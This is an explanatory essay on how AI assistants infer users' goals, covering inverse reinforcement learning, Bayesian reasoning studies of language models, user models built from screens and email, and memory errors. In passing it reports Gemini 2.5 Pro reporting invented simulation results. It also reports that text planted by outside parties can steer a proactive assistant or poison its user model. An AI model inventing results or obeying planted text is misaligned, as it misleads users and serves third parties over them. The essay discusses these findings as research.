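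Multiplying likelihoods treats the actions as independent given the goal, but the student probably made one decision and carried it out in three keystrokes. An assistant that counted each deleted sentence as a separate action would multiply by the deletion likelihood three times and put the probability of withdrawal at 45% before the student had opened anything. A detailed log of clicks and keystrokes makes this double counting more likely.

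The second limit is that the method can never assign any probability to a goal missing from its list. If the student is about to move the sentences to the discussion, the method will divide that goal's share of the probability among the three listed goals and still report a confident answer.

### Many reward functions fit one behaviour

A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is, so it can express tradeoffs that a short list of named goals can't, such as whether the student would rather submit nine pages with the caveats or eight without them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for good behaviour.

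*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour and describes the full set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. That set is large, and it always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, since under that function no behaviour does better than any other. Ng and Russell call this difficulty degeneracy, and because of it an algorithm needs an extra rule for choosing among the candidates.

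Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Another kind matters, but the right observations resolve it. A student who wants short papers and a student who wants papers without weak claims might make the same edits to this draft. If the next paper goes to a journal with no page limit, only the second student will keep cutting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a version of this idea in 2021 for people whose choices are random in a certain way. Observing such a person pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify that reward. So can observing them under two different discount factors, which set how much less they value later rewards than immediate ones.

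The theorem covers people who deviate from the best choice in a known way. When nobody knows how rational a person is, observing them in different environments may not help to infer their goals.

### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two unknown parts. One is the reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which stands for everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including their biases and blunders. Together the two produce the person's *policy* π, a complete account of how they would act in every situation:

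p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and being asked for the first. For any reward function, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann strengthen the point by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict the person perfectly, so no further observation can help.

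Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and they describe several explanations that are about as simple as any explanation could be:

- **No preferences.** The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
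- **Perfect success.** The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- **Perfect failure.** The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst available action.

Each of these needs little more than a copy of the policy, and any explanation that reproduces the policy has to contain that information. An explanation that people would find sensible also has to state which actions were mistakes and how large each bias was. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, an effect called anchoring, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper has to include details like that, which makes it longer than the absurd accounts.

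Even a sensible account has an opposite that is almost as simple. Suppose the student is a fairly competent writer who wants an honest paper. Reversing both the preferences and the competence gives a student who wants a dishonest paper and is fairly incompetent at producing one. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the instruction to "reverse both" adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

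Acting on the wrong explanation could turn out very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the user's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are reasonable in the paper's sense. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements and by the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, and is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a preference from its opposite.

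People infer each other's preferences and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these *normative assumptions* don't come from observation alone.

Christiano had approached a similar problem from the practical side in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because real systems have less data and computing power, but he thinks it remains wide open.

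Many purposes do not require a model of human error. A system that only needs to match an expert can copy the expert, and more accurate predictions make better copies. To do better than the expert, a system has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out. A perfect predictor of the student would reproduce the student's overclaiming. Goal inference therefore improves on imitation only with a model of human error, which Christiano expects to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

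Asking the student helps a great deal in practice, because most people are fairly reliable about why they deleted a sentence a minute ago. It doesn't fully remove the difficulty, though. Christiano's table already includes what a person would say in reply to any question, and people also misreport their reasons. Treating an answer as good evidence is still a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one.

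### Whether narrow tasks escape the problem

An office assistant doesn't have to work out everything a person values. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in domains narrow enough that people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. In his examples, it can handle driving from one place to another but probably not designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer people's goals.

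The draft paper is a fair test of this reply. If we assume only that students usually do things that help them get what they want, we can rule out the student who wants nothing and the one who fails at everything, neither of whom matters when designing a writing assistant. The remaining possible goals are the page limit, clarity and withdrawal, and a competent student might make the same edit for any of them. Further observations can distinguish these goals, as the data file did, so the impossibility result matters little for most editing.

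The assumption works less well when the student makes a mistake. Suppose the student is tired and deletes a caveat that the argument needs. A noisily rational model allows for such slips but assigns them a low probability, so an assistant using it will usually infer a goal that the deletion serves. If the assistant then removes similar caveats, it will spread the mistake through the paper. To restore the caveat instead, it would need a reason to think the deletion was an error, and the assumption that students mostly know what they are doing makes an error seem less likely.

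Narrowing the task does not by itself prevent errors in goal inference, because a user's false beliefs can mislead a system even in a task as small as logging in. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecification, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. In another of their examples, a system that infers goals from keystrokes might conclude that a user who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords wants to reset them.

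Wrong assumptions about what a person can do mislead in the same way. If a supervisor has locked the abstract, the student can't remove the claim from it. An assistant that doesn't know about the lock will take the unchanged abstract as evidence that the student still believes the claim.

Each of these errors can be accounted for once somebody has thought of it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues account for limited foresight by modelling a person as someone who plans a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. Such a person can start down a path that turns out to be a dead end, so the system can infer their goal from a failed attempt. The same approach would handle a student who cuts a paragraph and then finds that a later section depends on it. It wouldn't handle forgotten passwords, which need a separate assumption.

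The reply therefore holds for much of what an editing assistant does, provided its designers have anticipated how people go wrong at the task. It is weaker for larger goals, because people are more likely to hold false beliefs, change their minds or procrastinate when a plan takes weeks.

### When more data makes the inference worse

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model of human behaviour that a system uses to infer goals and how the person behaves. More data normally corrects a bad guess, but with a misspecified model it can increase the system's confidence in that guess.

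Steinhardt and Evans demonstrate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working subtracts 1 from her total reward, finishing adds R, and finishing later adds slightly less. The system observes her choices to estimate R, or how much she cares about the paper. Alice puts the paper off until the last possible day and then finishes it.

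One version of the system assumes that Alice chooses optimally, apart from some random noise. An optimal person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. The system therefore counts every day she relaxes as further evidence that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper.

The second version also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to weigh immediate costs and pleasures far more heavily than slightly later ones. Someone with this tendency can care a lot about a paper and still prefer, every morning, to start tomorrow. In this version, the estimated probability that Alice doesn't care never gets high.

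As a simplified example, suppose a system assumes that people who care about a paper put it off on 30% of days, and people who don't care put it off on 90%. Each idle day triples the odds that Alice doesn't care, so if the odds start even, after six idle days they are 729 to 1 that she doesn't. But if people who care also put papers off on 90% of days until the deadline is close, those six days are no evidence either way, and the correct odds are still even.

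When Alice finally does the work, the first system can explain the whole sequence only by inferring that she acts largely at random, not that she cared all along. After nine days of observations, its estimate of R is back to about where it started. An assistant relying on it would have been most confident that the paper didn't matter in the days just before the deadline, when she could most have used help.

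Checking the system's predictions might not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the right goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily score lower, and a developer comparing the two would choose the first. The error appears only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal became available, the first system would predict that the person would ignore it and continue the boring work.

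A closer look might reveal the first system's error, because people who study for an exam don't study like people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet for years the programs that best predicted the next word treated language as a simple chain. The precedent looks weaker now because large language models, which also learn by predicting the next word, have learned a good deal of grammar and much about why people do things.

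### Language models as a source of goals

Older systems needed somebody to write the list of possible goals. A language model can produce one on request, and the list for the student would probably include moving the sentences to the discussion. The model's training text also gives it a rough prior over those goals and some knowledge of what people with each goal tend to do.

Several research systems use a language model to supply these ingredients and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. *AutoToM* (2025) asks a model to propose what a person might want or believe, discards the implausible proposals, has the model estimate the probabilities, and combines them with Bayes' rule. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes preferences a person might have and reasons about which actions each would make likely.

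Language models also supply something like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Their training text is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising what others do, so a model is unlikely to suggest that the student wants a dishonest paper and keeps failing to write one. This may be the best practical answer so far to the impossibility result, but it doesn't give the assumptions a firmer basis. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A model trained on such judgements will have absorbed some mixture of them.

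The prior also has a weakness, in that it favours common goals. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that, without special training, language models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Suppose that most writing about deleted sentences concerns page limits, so a model starts with 90% for the page limit, 8% for clarity and 2% for withdrawal. With the same likelihoods as before, the deletions and the data file leave the page limit at 71% and withdrawal at only 21%. This prior may be accurate across all students, but those with unusual reasons have to provide much more evidence before the assistant infers their goal correctly.

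Van Steenkiste and Linzen were describing a study they carried out with others, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In the study, models recommended flights to 624 simulated users. Each user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, which the model couldn't see. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had chosen. After each round, the researchers tested the model on new sets of flights.

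A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round, and Google's small Gemma 2 model was right only 37% of the time after thirty rounds. People playing the assistant reached 47%.

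The preferences the models said they had inferred often didn't match their recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences and calculated which flight those ratings implied. For the untrained models, this flight matched the actual recommendation between 21% and 53% of the time. The ratings were often more accurate than the recommendations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings implied the right flight 57% of the time, while its recommendations were right 51% of the time. People were inconsistent too, with a match in 42% of cases. An assistant that tells the student "you seem to be shortening the paper" may therefore be acting on a different inference, and correcting the statement might not correct the behaviour.

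Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, which raised its final score from 37% to 61%. Fine-tuning it instead on the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of them wrong, raised the score to 76%. The program's early mistakes are sensible guesses given the evidence so far, and copying them teaches a model how much weight to give that evidence. The always-correct assistant always recommends the right flight from the first round, which no real assistant could do. The fine-tuned models also did better at recommending hotels and shopping for real products, which they had not been trained on.

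In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models. The version of Gemma that had learned from the Bayesian program gave the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version that had learned from correct answers. When the program-trained version differed, it leaned towards the program's second choice, as a good reasoner would when the options are close. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers more accurately than from those of the other version.

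These results come from conditions that favoured goal inference in one respect, because the simulated users always picked the flight that best fitted their preferences, and those preferences never changed. The Bayesian program's model of the users was exactly right, so the experiment didn't test a case like Alice's procrastination.

### Whether the probabilities follow Bayes' rule

The models in the flight experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better at this kind of calculation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models of that time, larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

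*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much it matters whether a model can reason at length before answering. In one test, models identified fictional proteins from a series of experiments, with every relevant probability in the prompt. In the other, they played Twenty Questions, and the researchers compared each model's conclusions with its own judgements of the individual answers. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian would have. With reasoning, the newer models calculated the protein probabilities almost exactly, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent in Twenty Questions for up to ten answers.

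In a harder protein test with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it sometimes reported invented results when it had no way to run one. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities contradict each other. If a model gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and the other 50%, and no draw is possible, a gambler can sell it a bet on each team at those odds and profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. When they asked related questions in separate chats, for almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma 4.

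This matters for assistants that check on a user's work at intervals. If an assistant looks at the student's draft every half hour in a fresh session, without its earlier estimates, the probabilities it gives the three goals at noon could be inconsistent with those it gave at 11:30, even if nothing has happened in between. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities from one conversation to the next.

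Another check is closer to what a goal-inferring assistant has to do. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models obey the law of total probability when they have to work out a hidden fact from the evidence:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

For the student, z is the goal and X might be removing the claim from the abstract. Take the posterior from the worked example, and suppose that a student who wants to withdraw the claim would remove it from the abstract 80% of the time, and a student with any other goal would do so 5% of the time. Summing over the goals gives a probability of about 61% that the student removes it. If a model's estimates match all these figures but its direct estimate of that probability is 40%, its estimates are inconsistent, and whether the assistant offers to edit the abstract could depend on how its designers phrased the question.

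Potash gave seven current models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked for each probability separately. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences, since the two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

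Nearly all the models were consistent when the records stated every number and the task was a simple calculation. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and the claim had several linked parts. A screen full of half-finished work is more like the second case. Potash also found that, in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, so an assistant could compare its direct answer with its sum and hold back when they disagree.

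Irrelevant material can also mislead an assistant that reads the whole screen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast stock returns and calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the models' forecasts ten times as incoherent. The student's train timetable and half-written email might likewise make an assistant's estimate of why three sentences were deleted less coherent.

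Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. In the protein test, the researchers supplied the likelihoods, and the model only had to combine them. With the student, the assistant has to estimate the chance that someone who has stopped believing a claim will open the data file, using whatever its training text contained. The worked example put that chance at 0.5. If the true figure is 0.1, the probability that the student is withdrawing the claim is 37%, but a model that uses 0.5 will calculate 75% even if its arithmetic is correct.

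## Keeping a model of the user over time

An assistant that estimates a user's goal from scratch at every check can contradict itself between checks, and it misses patterns that take more than one session to see. It might take months of drafts to notice that the student always cuts caveats the night before a deadline and restores them when the referees complain. To use a pattern like that, the assistant has to keep a user model. It then needs a way to decide how sure to be of each entry, when to discount it as it ages, and what to do when new evidence conflicts with it.

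*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the General User Model, a list of ordinary English sentences about a person, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. While Shaikh was writing the paper, the list included statements that Shaikh was resolving an advisor's comments (0.7) and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). Horvitz's earlier system, Lumière, relied instead on variables chosen in advance.

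### How the General User Model works

When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A model that can read images transcribes what is on the screen and describes what the user has been doing over the last few screenshots. All later steps work on text, so the system can also take in emails, notifications or an exercise log.

A language model then proposes statements about the user. It first writes out how the new observation relates to the user, then the statement, then a confidence score. From a friend's wedding invitation, it might infer that the user is invited to a wedding (1.0) and, though the invitation doesn't mention it, that they need to buy or rent a suit (0.4). The model is instructed to give conservative scores, since a program can be on the screen without getting much of the user's attention. Each statement is linked to the observations behind it.

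The model also gives each statement a decay score, because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date faster than "is a PhD student". When the system searches its list, it multiplies each statement's relevance to the search by a factor that shrinks with age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−α × k × age)

Here α is the decay score, k is a constant set to 2, and age is in days. If α runs from 0 to 1, a statement with α = 0.4 keeps 45% of its relevance after one day and 0.4% after a week. A statement with α = 0.1 keeps 82% after a day and 25% after a week, but only 0.2% after a month. Even a lasting fact would therefore sink in the search results unless new observations led the system to rewrite it, or the search left decay out, which is an option. (The paper's examples describe the scale the other way round, with 1.0 for being a PhD student, but in the formula a higher score fades faster.)

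Decay affects only how easily a search finds a statement, not the statement's confidence score. A false statement scored at 0.9 will still have that score if a search returns it a month later.

Each new statement triggers a search for related old ones. A language model sorts the results into those that say the same thing, those on a similar subject and those that are unrelated, and then rewrites the related statements in the light of the new evidence. Shaikh and colleagues give this example, with scores out of ten:

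| | Statement | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" | 6 | 4 |
| New | "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting" | 6 | 2 |
| Revised | "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" | 10 | 1 |

The revised statement happens to be true, as the first author acknowledges. But it is stronger than either of the statements it came from, and it has the highest possible confidence and the slowest decay. Two observations that support the same claim should raise confidence in that claim. Here the claim itself also became stronger, going from looking at recipes to being distracted by them. The same could happen with the student's edits. "Deleted three cautious sentences" and a similar entry from the next draft might combine into "prefers to cut hedges", with a score of 10, even if the student had a different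 reason each time.

New evidence can also lower the confidence in a statement. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays on the list so the user can see it, but searches skip it by default.

### Accuracy and calibration

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people each exported the last 200 messages from their main inbox, and the system read them in order. Each participant then judged the truth of 30 statements about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. One reduced version revised its statements but compared them only with recent ones. The other wrote statements from the current email alone, with no revision and no confidence scores. Participants also compared sets of statements from the three versions and chose the better set.

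| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| Revision without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Neither | 74% | – | 42% |

The *Brier score* measures how far confidence scores are from the truth, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For each of the n statements, p is the confidence, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A statement given 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

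The three accuracy figures are too close to show a real difference. Retrieval did improve the confidence scores, cutting their Brier score by more than half. This is probably because related emails are often far apart in an inbox. A system that compares a new email only with its latest statements will tend to miss the old statement that the email confirms or contradicts.

The system's unadjusted confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.17, only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, the share that were true. Giving every statement 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The confidence scores were still informative, because every statement with the top score was accurate. Nearly all the calibration error came from underconfidence, with statements turning out true more often than their scores implied, and rescaling could correct much of that.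 Underconfidence is also safer than overconfidence in a user model, because it leads an assistant to hold back or ask rather than act on something false.

The second study used people's screens instead of their email. Five people ran the system on their computers for five days as part of Gumbo, an assistant that uses the model to make suggestions and to judge whether each is worth an interruption. They rated 79% of the sampled statements accurate, about the same as in the email study. The Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than if the system had given every statement a confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless call this calibrated and again attribute the error to underconfidence, though a few statements were both confident and wrong. The system also sometimes invented programs that weren't on the user's computer. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or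 friends of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher.

The accuracy figures also depend on how informative the statements are. In the email study, one participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware investments can lose money, which must be true of nearly every email user. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the General User Model with a method that looks for motives by grouping observations from a whole day, inferring reasons that could explain them, and then repeating the process across days. Nine people rated statements from both systems on a scale from −3 to 3. The General User Model scored 1.72 for accuracy but −0.37 for revealing something important about who the person is, while the motive-seeking method scored 1.30 and 1.17. With so few people, the difference in accuracy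 could be due to chance.

The General User Model, for example, recorded that one man used a particular timer website as part of his work routine. The other method inferred that his productivity tools reflected an intention to work but often didn't direct what he did, and that he turned to them only after tasks had piled up. An assistant could do more with the second statement, but it could also do more damage if the statement were wrong. For the student, "is shortening a conference paper" would probably count as accurate as long as the draft got shorter, whatever the reason for the deletions. High accuracy on statements like that is weak evidence that a system infers goals well, because the safest statements don't distinguish between the possible goals.

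Stored context seems to help with later predictions. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, describe Coco, a desktop assistant that uses the General User Model for its long-term memory. They tested how well Coco could predict when simulated users would want help. With one small model, removing the accumulated context lowered the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.39. That context included recent observations as well as the lasting statements, so the experiment doesn't show how much the statements contributed by themselves.

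### Other people's words

Much of what appears on a person's screen, including most of their inbox, comes from other people. A user model has to work out what, if anything, can be inferred from each message about the person who received it.

One participant in the email study found that the system had inferred statements about their interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. An assistant could make the same mistake with honest text. If the student opens a rival's paper arguing that the effect does hold in older adults, the assistant might record that the student believes it. It could also attribute the doubts in the supervisor's margin comment to the student, and so record a guess about why the student made the deletion as a fact.

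Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found similar errors when they adapted the General User Model to read ChatGPT histories. They showed 18 regular users 215 inferences from their own conversations. The participants rated 77% of them accurate, but another 10% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for a role, and the system mistook a detail of the job for a fact about the applicant. It gave another participant someone else's name. In a third case, it treated a single request as a habit. Participants chose half of the inferences and the software chose the rest for their sensitivity, so the percentages may not hold for inferences in general.

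People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Anyone who can put text in front of the assistant, by sending an email or publishing a page the user will visit, may be able to make it record a wish the user doesn't have. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests with simulated users that text from an outside party could steer a proactive assistant towards that party's aims. A false entry in a user model could have wider effects than a single bad recommendation, because every application that consults the model would receive it.

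Shaikh and colleagues suggest filtering out malicious content, much as email services filter spam, and asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. Confirmation would catch a sudden interest in cryptocurrency but would be less useful against planted text that fits the person's habits. The system would also ask users to confirm real changes of mind, such as when a student withdraws a claim after defending it for a year.

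A user model built from genuine messages can still be wrong if they cover only one part of the person's life. Some models in the email study centred on a participant's finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. One participant said the account wasn't representative of their life. The period of observation also matters. A participant in Zhao and colleagues' study found several inferences skewed because the software had observed her only during spring break. They described her that week, but she didn't recognise herself in them more generally. More observation would help in her case, but not with an inbox that contains only bills and newsletters.

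### The privacy check

A system that reads the whole screen will read things the user never meant to share. The General User Model therefore checks an observation before turning it into statements. The check draws on *contextual integrity*, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness doesn't expect the doctor to tell the patient's employer.

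To apply this, the system searches the user model for what the user usually shares and with whom. A language model then answers five questions: whether the observation discloses anything new, what type of information it is, who it is about, who would receive it, and whether it should be passed on. In the paper's example, a professor types a password into a bank's website. The user model contains statements that the professor is careful with login details and discusses money only with his spouse, so the system blocks the observation.

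Participants in the email study could flag a statement as a privacy violation by declining to rate it. They flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements, or about 4%. One person flagged two and was surprised that the system had named some of their friends. The person with the phishing email flagged three. None of the statements contained a credit card number, phone number or address copied from an email. These results are encouraging, but each person saw only ten statements from the full system, and a list that grows for months will contain many more. Shaikh and colleagues also didn't measure how many statements people would have flagged with the check switched off, so it is hard to tell how much the check helped.

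The check has a design weakness because it uses the system's own inferences about the user to decide what the system may learn. A participant in the screen study found that the system had saved inferences on sensitive topics, apparently because they had discussed those topics with other people, although doing so didn't give the system permission to record them. The participant thought the standard should be stricter than a person's behaviour implies, and that users should be able to inspect the check's decisions. The check also doesn't protect the other people in those conversations, who hadn't agreed to appear in someone else's user model.

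### When a wrong interpretation stays in memory

A wrong guess about one edit may lead to only one bad suggestion. If the assistant stores the guess, it becomes part of the evidence for later guesses, and how the assistant words it matters.

*When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with first-person video and a record of where the wearer was looking. A model answered questions about early moments in a video, such as what object the person was looking at. It then answered questions about later moments, including what the person would do next, with three of its earlier answers as context. The researchers stored those answers in three forms: the bare answer, such as "a tomato"; a fluent interpretation, such as that the person was preparing to cut the tomato; and an entry with separate fields for what the model observed, what it inferred, what was uncertain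 and what period the entry applied to.

They then compared the model's later answers with its answers without any history. A change is harmful if the history turned a right answer into a wrong one, and helpful if it did the reverse.

| Form of the stored answers | Harmful changes when all three were wrong | Helpful changes when all three were right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| Fluent interpretation | 13.7% | 50.6% |
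| Four separate fields | 6.0% | 47.9% |

Rewriting answers as fluent interpretations nearly doubled the harm from wrong answers. It also made correct answers more useful, so banning interpretation would lose that benefit. The four fields removed the extra harm and kept most of the extra benefit. A second model showed the same pattern, though its results for helpful changes were less certain.

Part of the effect probably comes from the new claims that the interpretations add, such as "preparing to cut", and not just from their wording. In a sample of 500 cases, harmful changes followed 10% of interpretations that only described visible objects, 21% of those about what the person was doing and 24% of those about what they might do next. The last group contained only 37 cases, so its figure is rough. Statements about goals resemble the last two groups more than the first.

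The experiment involved gaze and video, not office work, and a "harmful" change was a wrong answer on a benchmark, not a harm to anyone. Cases in which all three earlier answers were wrong made up about 10% of the total. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an office assistant would go wrong, but an office assistant does store the same kind of material. The General User Model keeps the observations behind each statement, yet an application that reads only "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" gets a fluent interpretation with the evidence left out. In the format that Ding and colleagues tested, an entry about the student might read:

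- **Observed:** Deleted three cautious sentences about older adults.
- **Inferred:** May be shortening the draft.
- **Uncertain:** Whether the student still believes the claim.
- **Temporal scope:** This edit to this draft.

A month later, an assistant that retrieves this entry has much less reason to cut the hedges from the student's next paper than an assistant that retrieves "prefers to cut hedges".

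Correcting a wrong entry seems to work better than deleting it. Ding and colleagues took 117 cases in which a fluent interpretation had led to a wrong answer and changed the stored entry most relevant to the question. Correcting the entry restored the right answer in 41% of cases, deleting it in 26%, and replacing it with neutral text of similar length in 11%. The researchers could consult the true answers when they made the corrections, whereas a real assistant would usually have to get them from the user. Some users would gladly provide them, like the participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study who wanted to reply that a habit inferred from a single request was wrong.

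People can correct an error only if they notice it. Shao and colleagues point out that users never confirm the General User Model's statements, and warn that an assistant which keeps adapting may overfit to passing behaviour. They recommend letting users inspect, edit and reset what it has learned. Gumbo already had a page where users could edit or delete statements, but two of its five users sometimes forgot that it was recording them, and people who forget this are unlikely to review its statements.

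Correcting one entry may not be enough, because other entries can depend on it. Suppose the assistant has used "prefers to cut hedges" to conclude that the student likes a blunt style and wants shorter feedback. Correcting that entry leaves those conclusions in place. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured this effect with an assistant that answered questions about fictional supply chains. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when the researchers corrected a false fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion.

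Only about a quarter of the conclusions that had ever depended on the false fact were wrong, so discarding all of them would be wasteful. A conclusion with two independent supports can survive the loss of one. If the student had also asked for shorter feedback in a message, the conclusion that they wanted it would stand whatever the deletions meant. Chae and colleagues had a language model record which memories materially supported each conclusion when it was first written. These records captured only about half of the links in the longest chains of reasoning, but that was enough to find at least 95% of the outdated conclusions. The facts in that test were simple yes-or-no statements, and the rules connecting them were explicit. Inferences about a person are vaguer, so tracing them would probably be harder.

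An assistant may keep using an entry even when it can identify the entry as out of date. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with what an assistant has stored about a user. Models that recognised a memory as outdated didn't reliably apply the update, and they were easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true. Suppose the student has decided to send the paper to a journal with no page limit, and then asks out of habit which footnotes could be cut. An assistant with this weakness might still list footnotes to cut, even if it could correctly answer a direct question about whether the limit applies.

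## Turning an inferred goal into an objective the assistant pursues

An inference about the student has no effect until the assistant turns it into an objective and uses that to decide what to produce. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this from a single look at the user's screen, without a stored user model, and tests it on people's own work.

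### Why a model trained for everyone gives generic help

While writing their paper, Lam and colleagues asked a language model for feedback on the introduction. It suggested replacing technical phrases, breaking up some sentences and moving implementation details to a later section. The advice was sound but would have suited almost any paper, whereas an experienced researcher would have commented on the argument.

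Developers have to choose a model's training objectives long before anyone knows who will use the model or for what, so training rewards answers that suit many people and purposes at once. *Just-in-Time Architectures for Specialized AI Interactions* (Lam, 2026) compares the result to talking to "a personal assistant, confidant, topic expert, and copyeditor all at once".

Training a model to get the highest average score can leave every user with second-best help. Suppose a third of users want help with their argument, a third with their statistics and a third with length. Advice about sentence style scores 6 out of 10 with all of them. Advice aimed at one need scores 10 with the users who have that need and 2 with everyone else, for an average of about 4.7. The model will therefore give advice about style, although every user would have preferred help with their own need.

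An assistant that guesses the user's need and is right with probability p can expect to score

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Advice based on a guessed goal beats generic advice, which scores 6, on average only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. If badly aimed advice scored 5 instead of 2, the guess would need only a chance above 20%. Whether the assistant should infer an objective therefore depends on how often the inference is right and how bad the help is when it is wrong.

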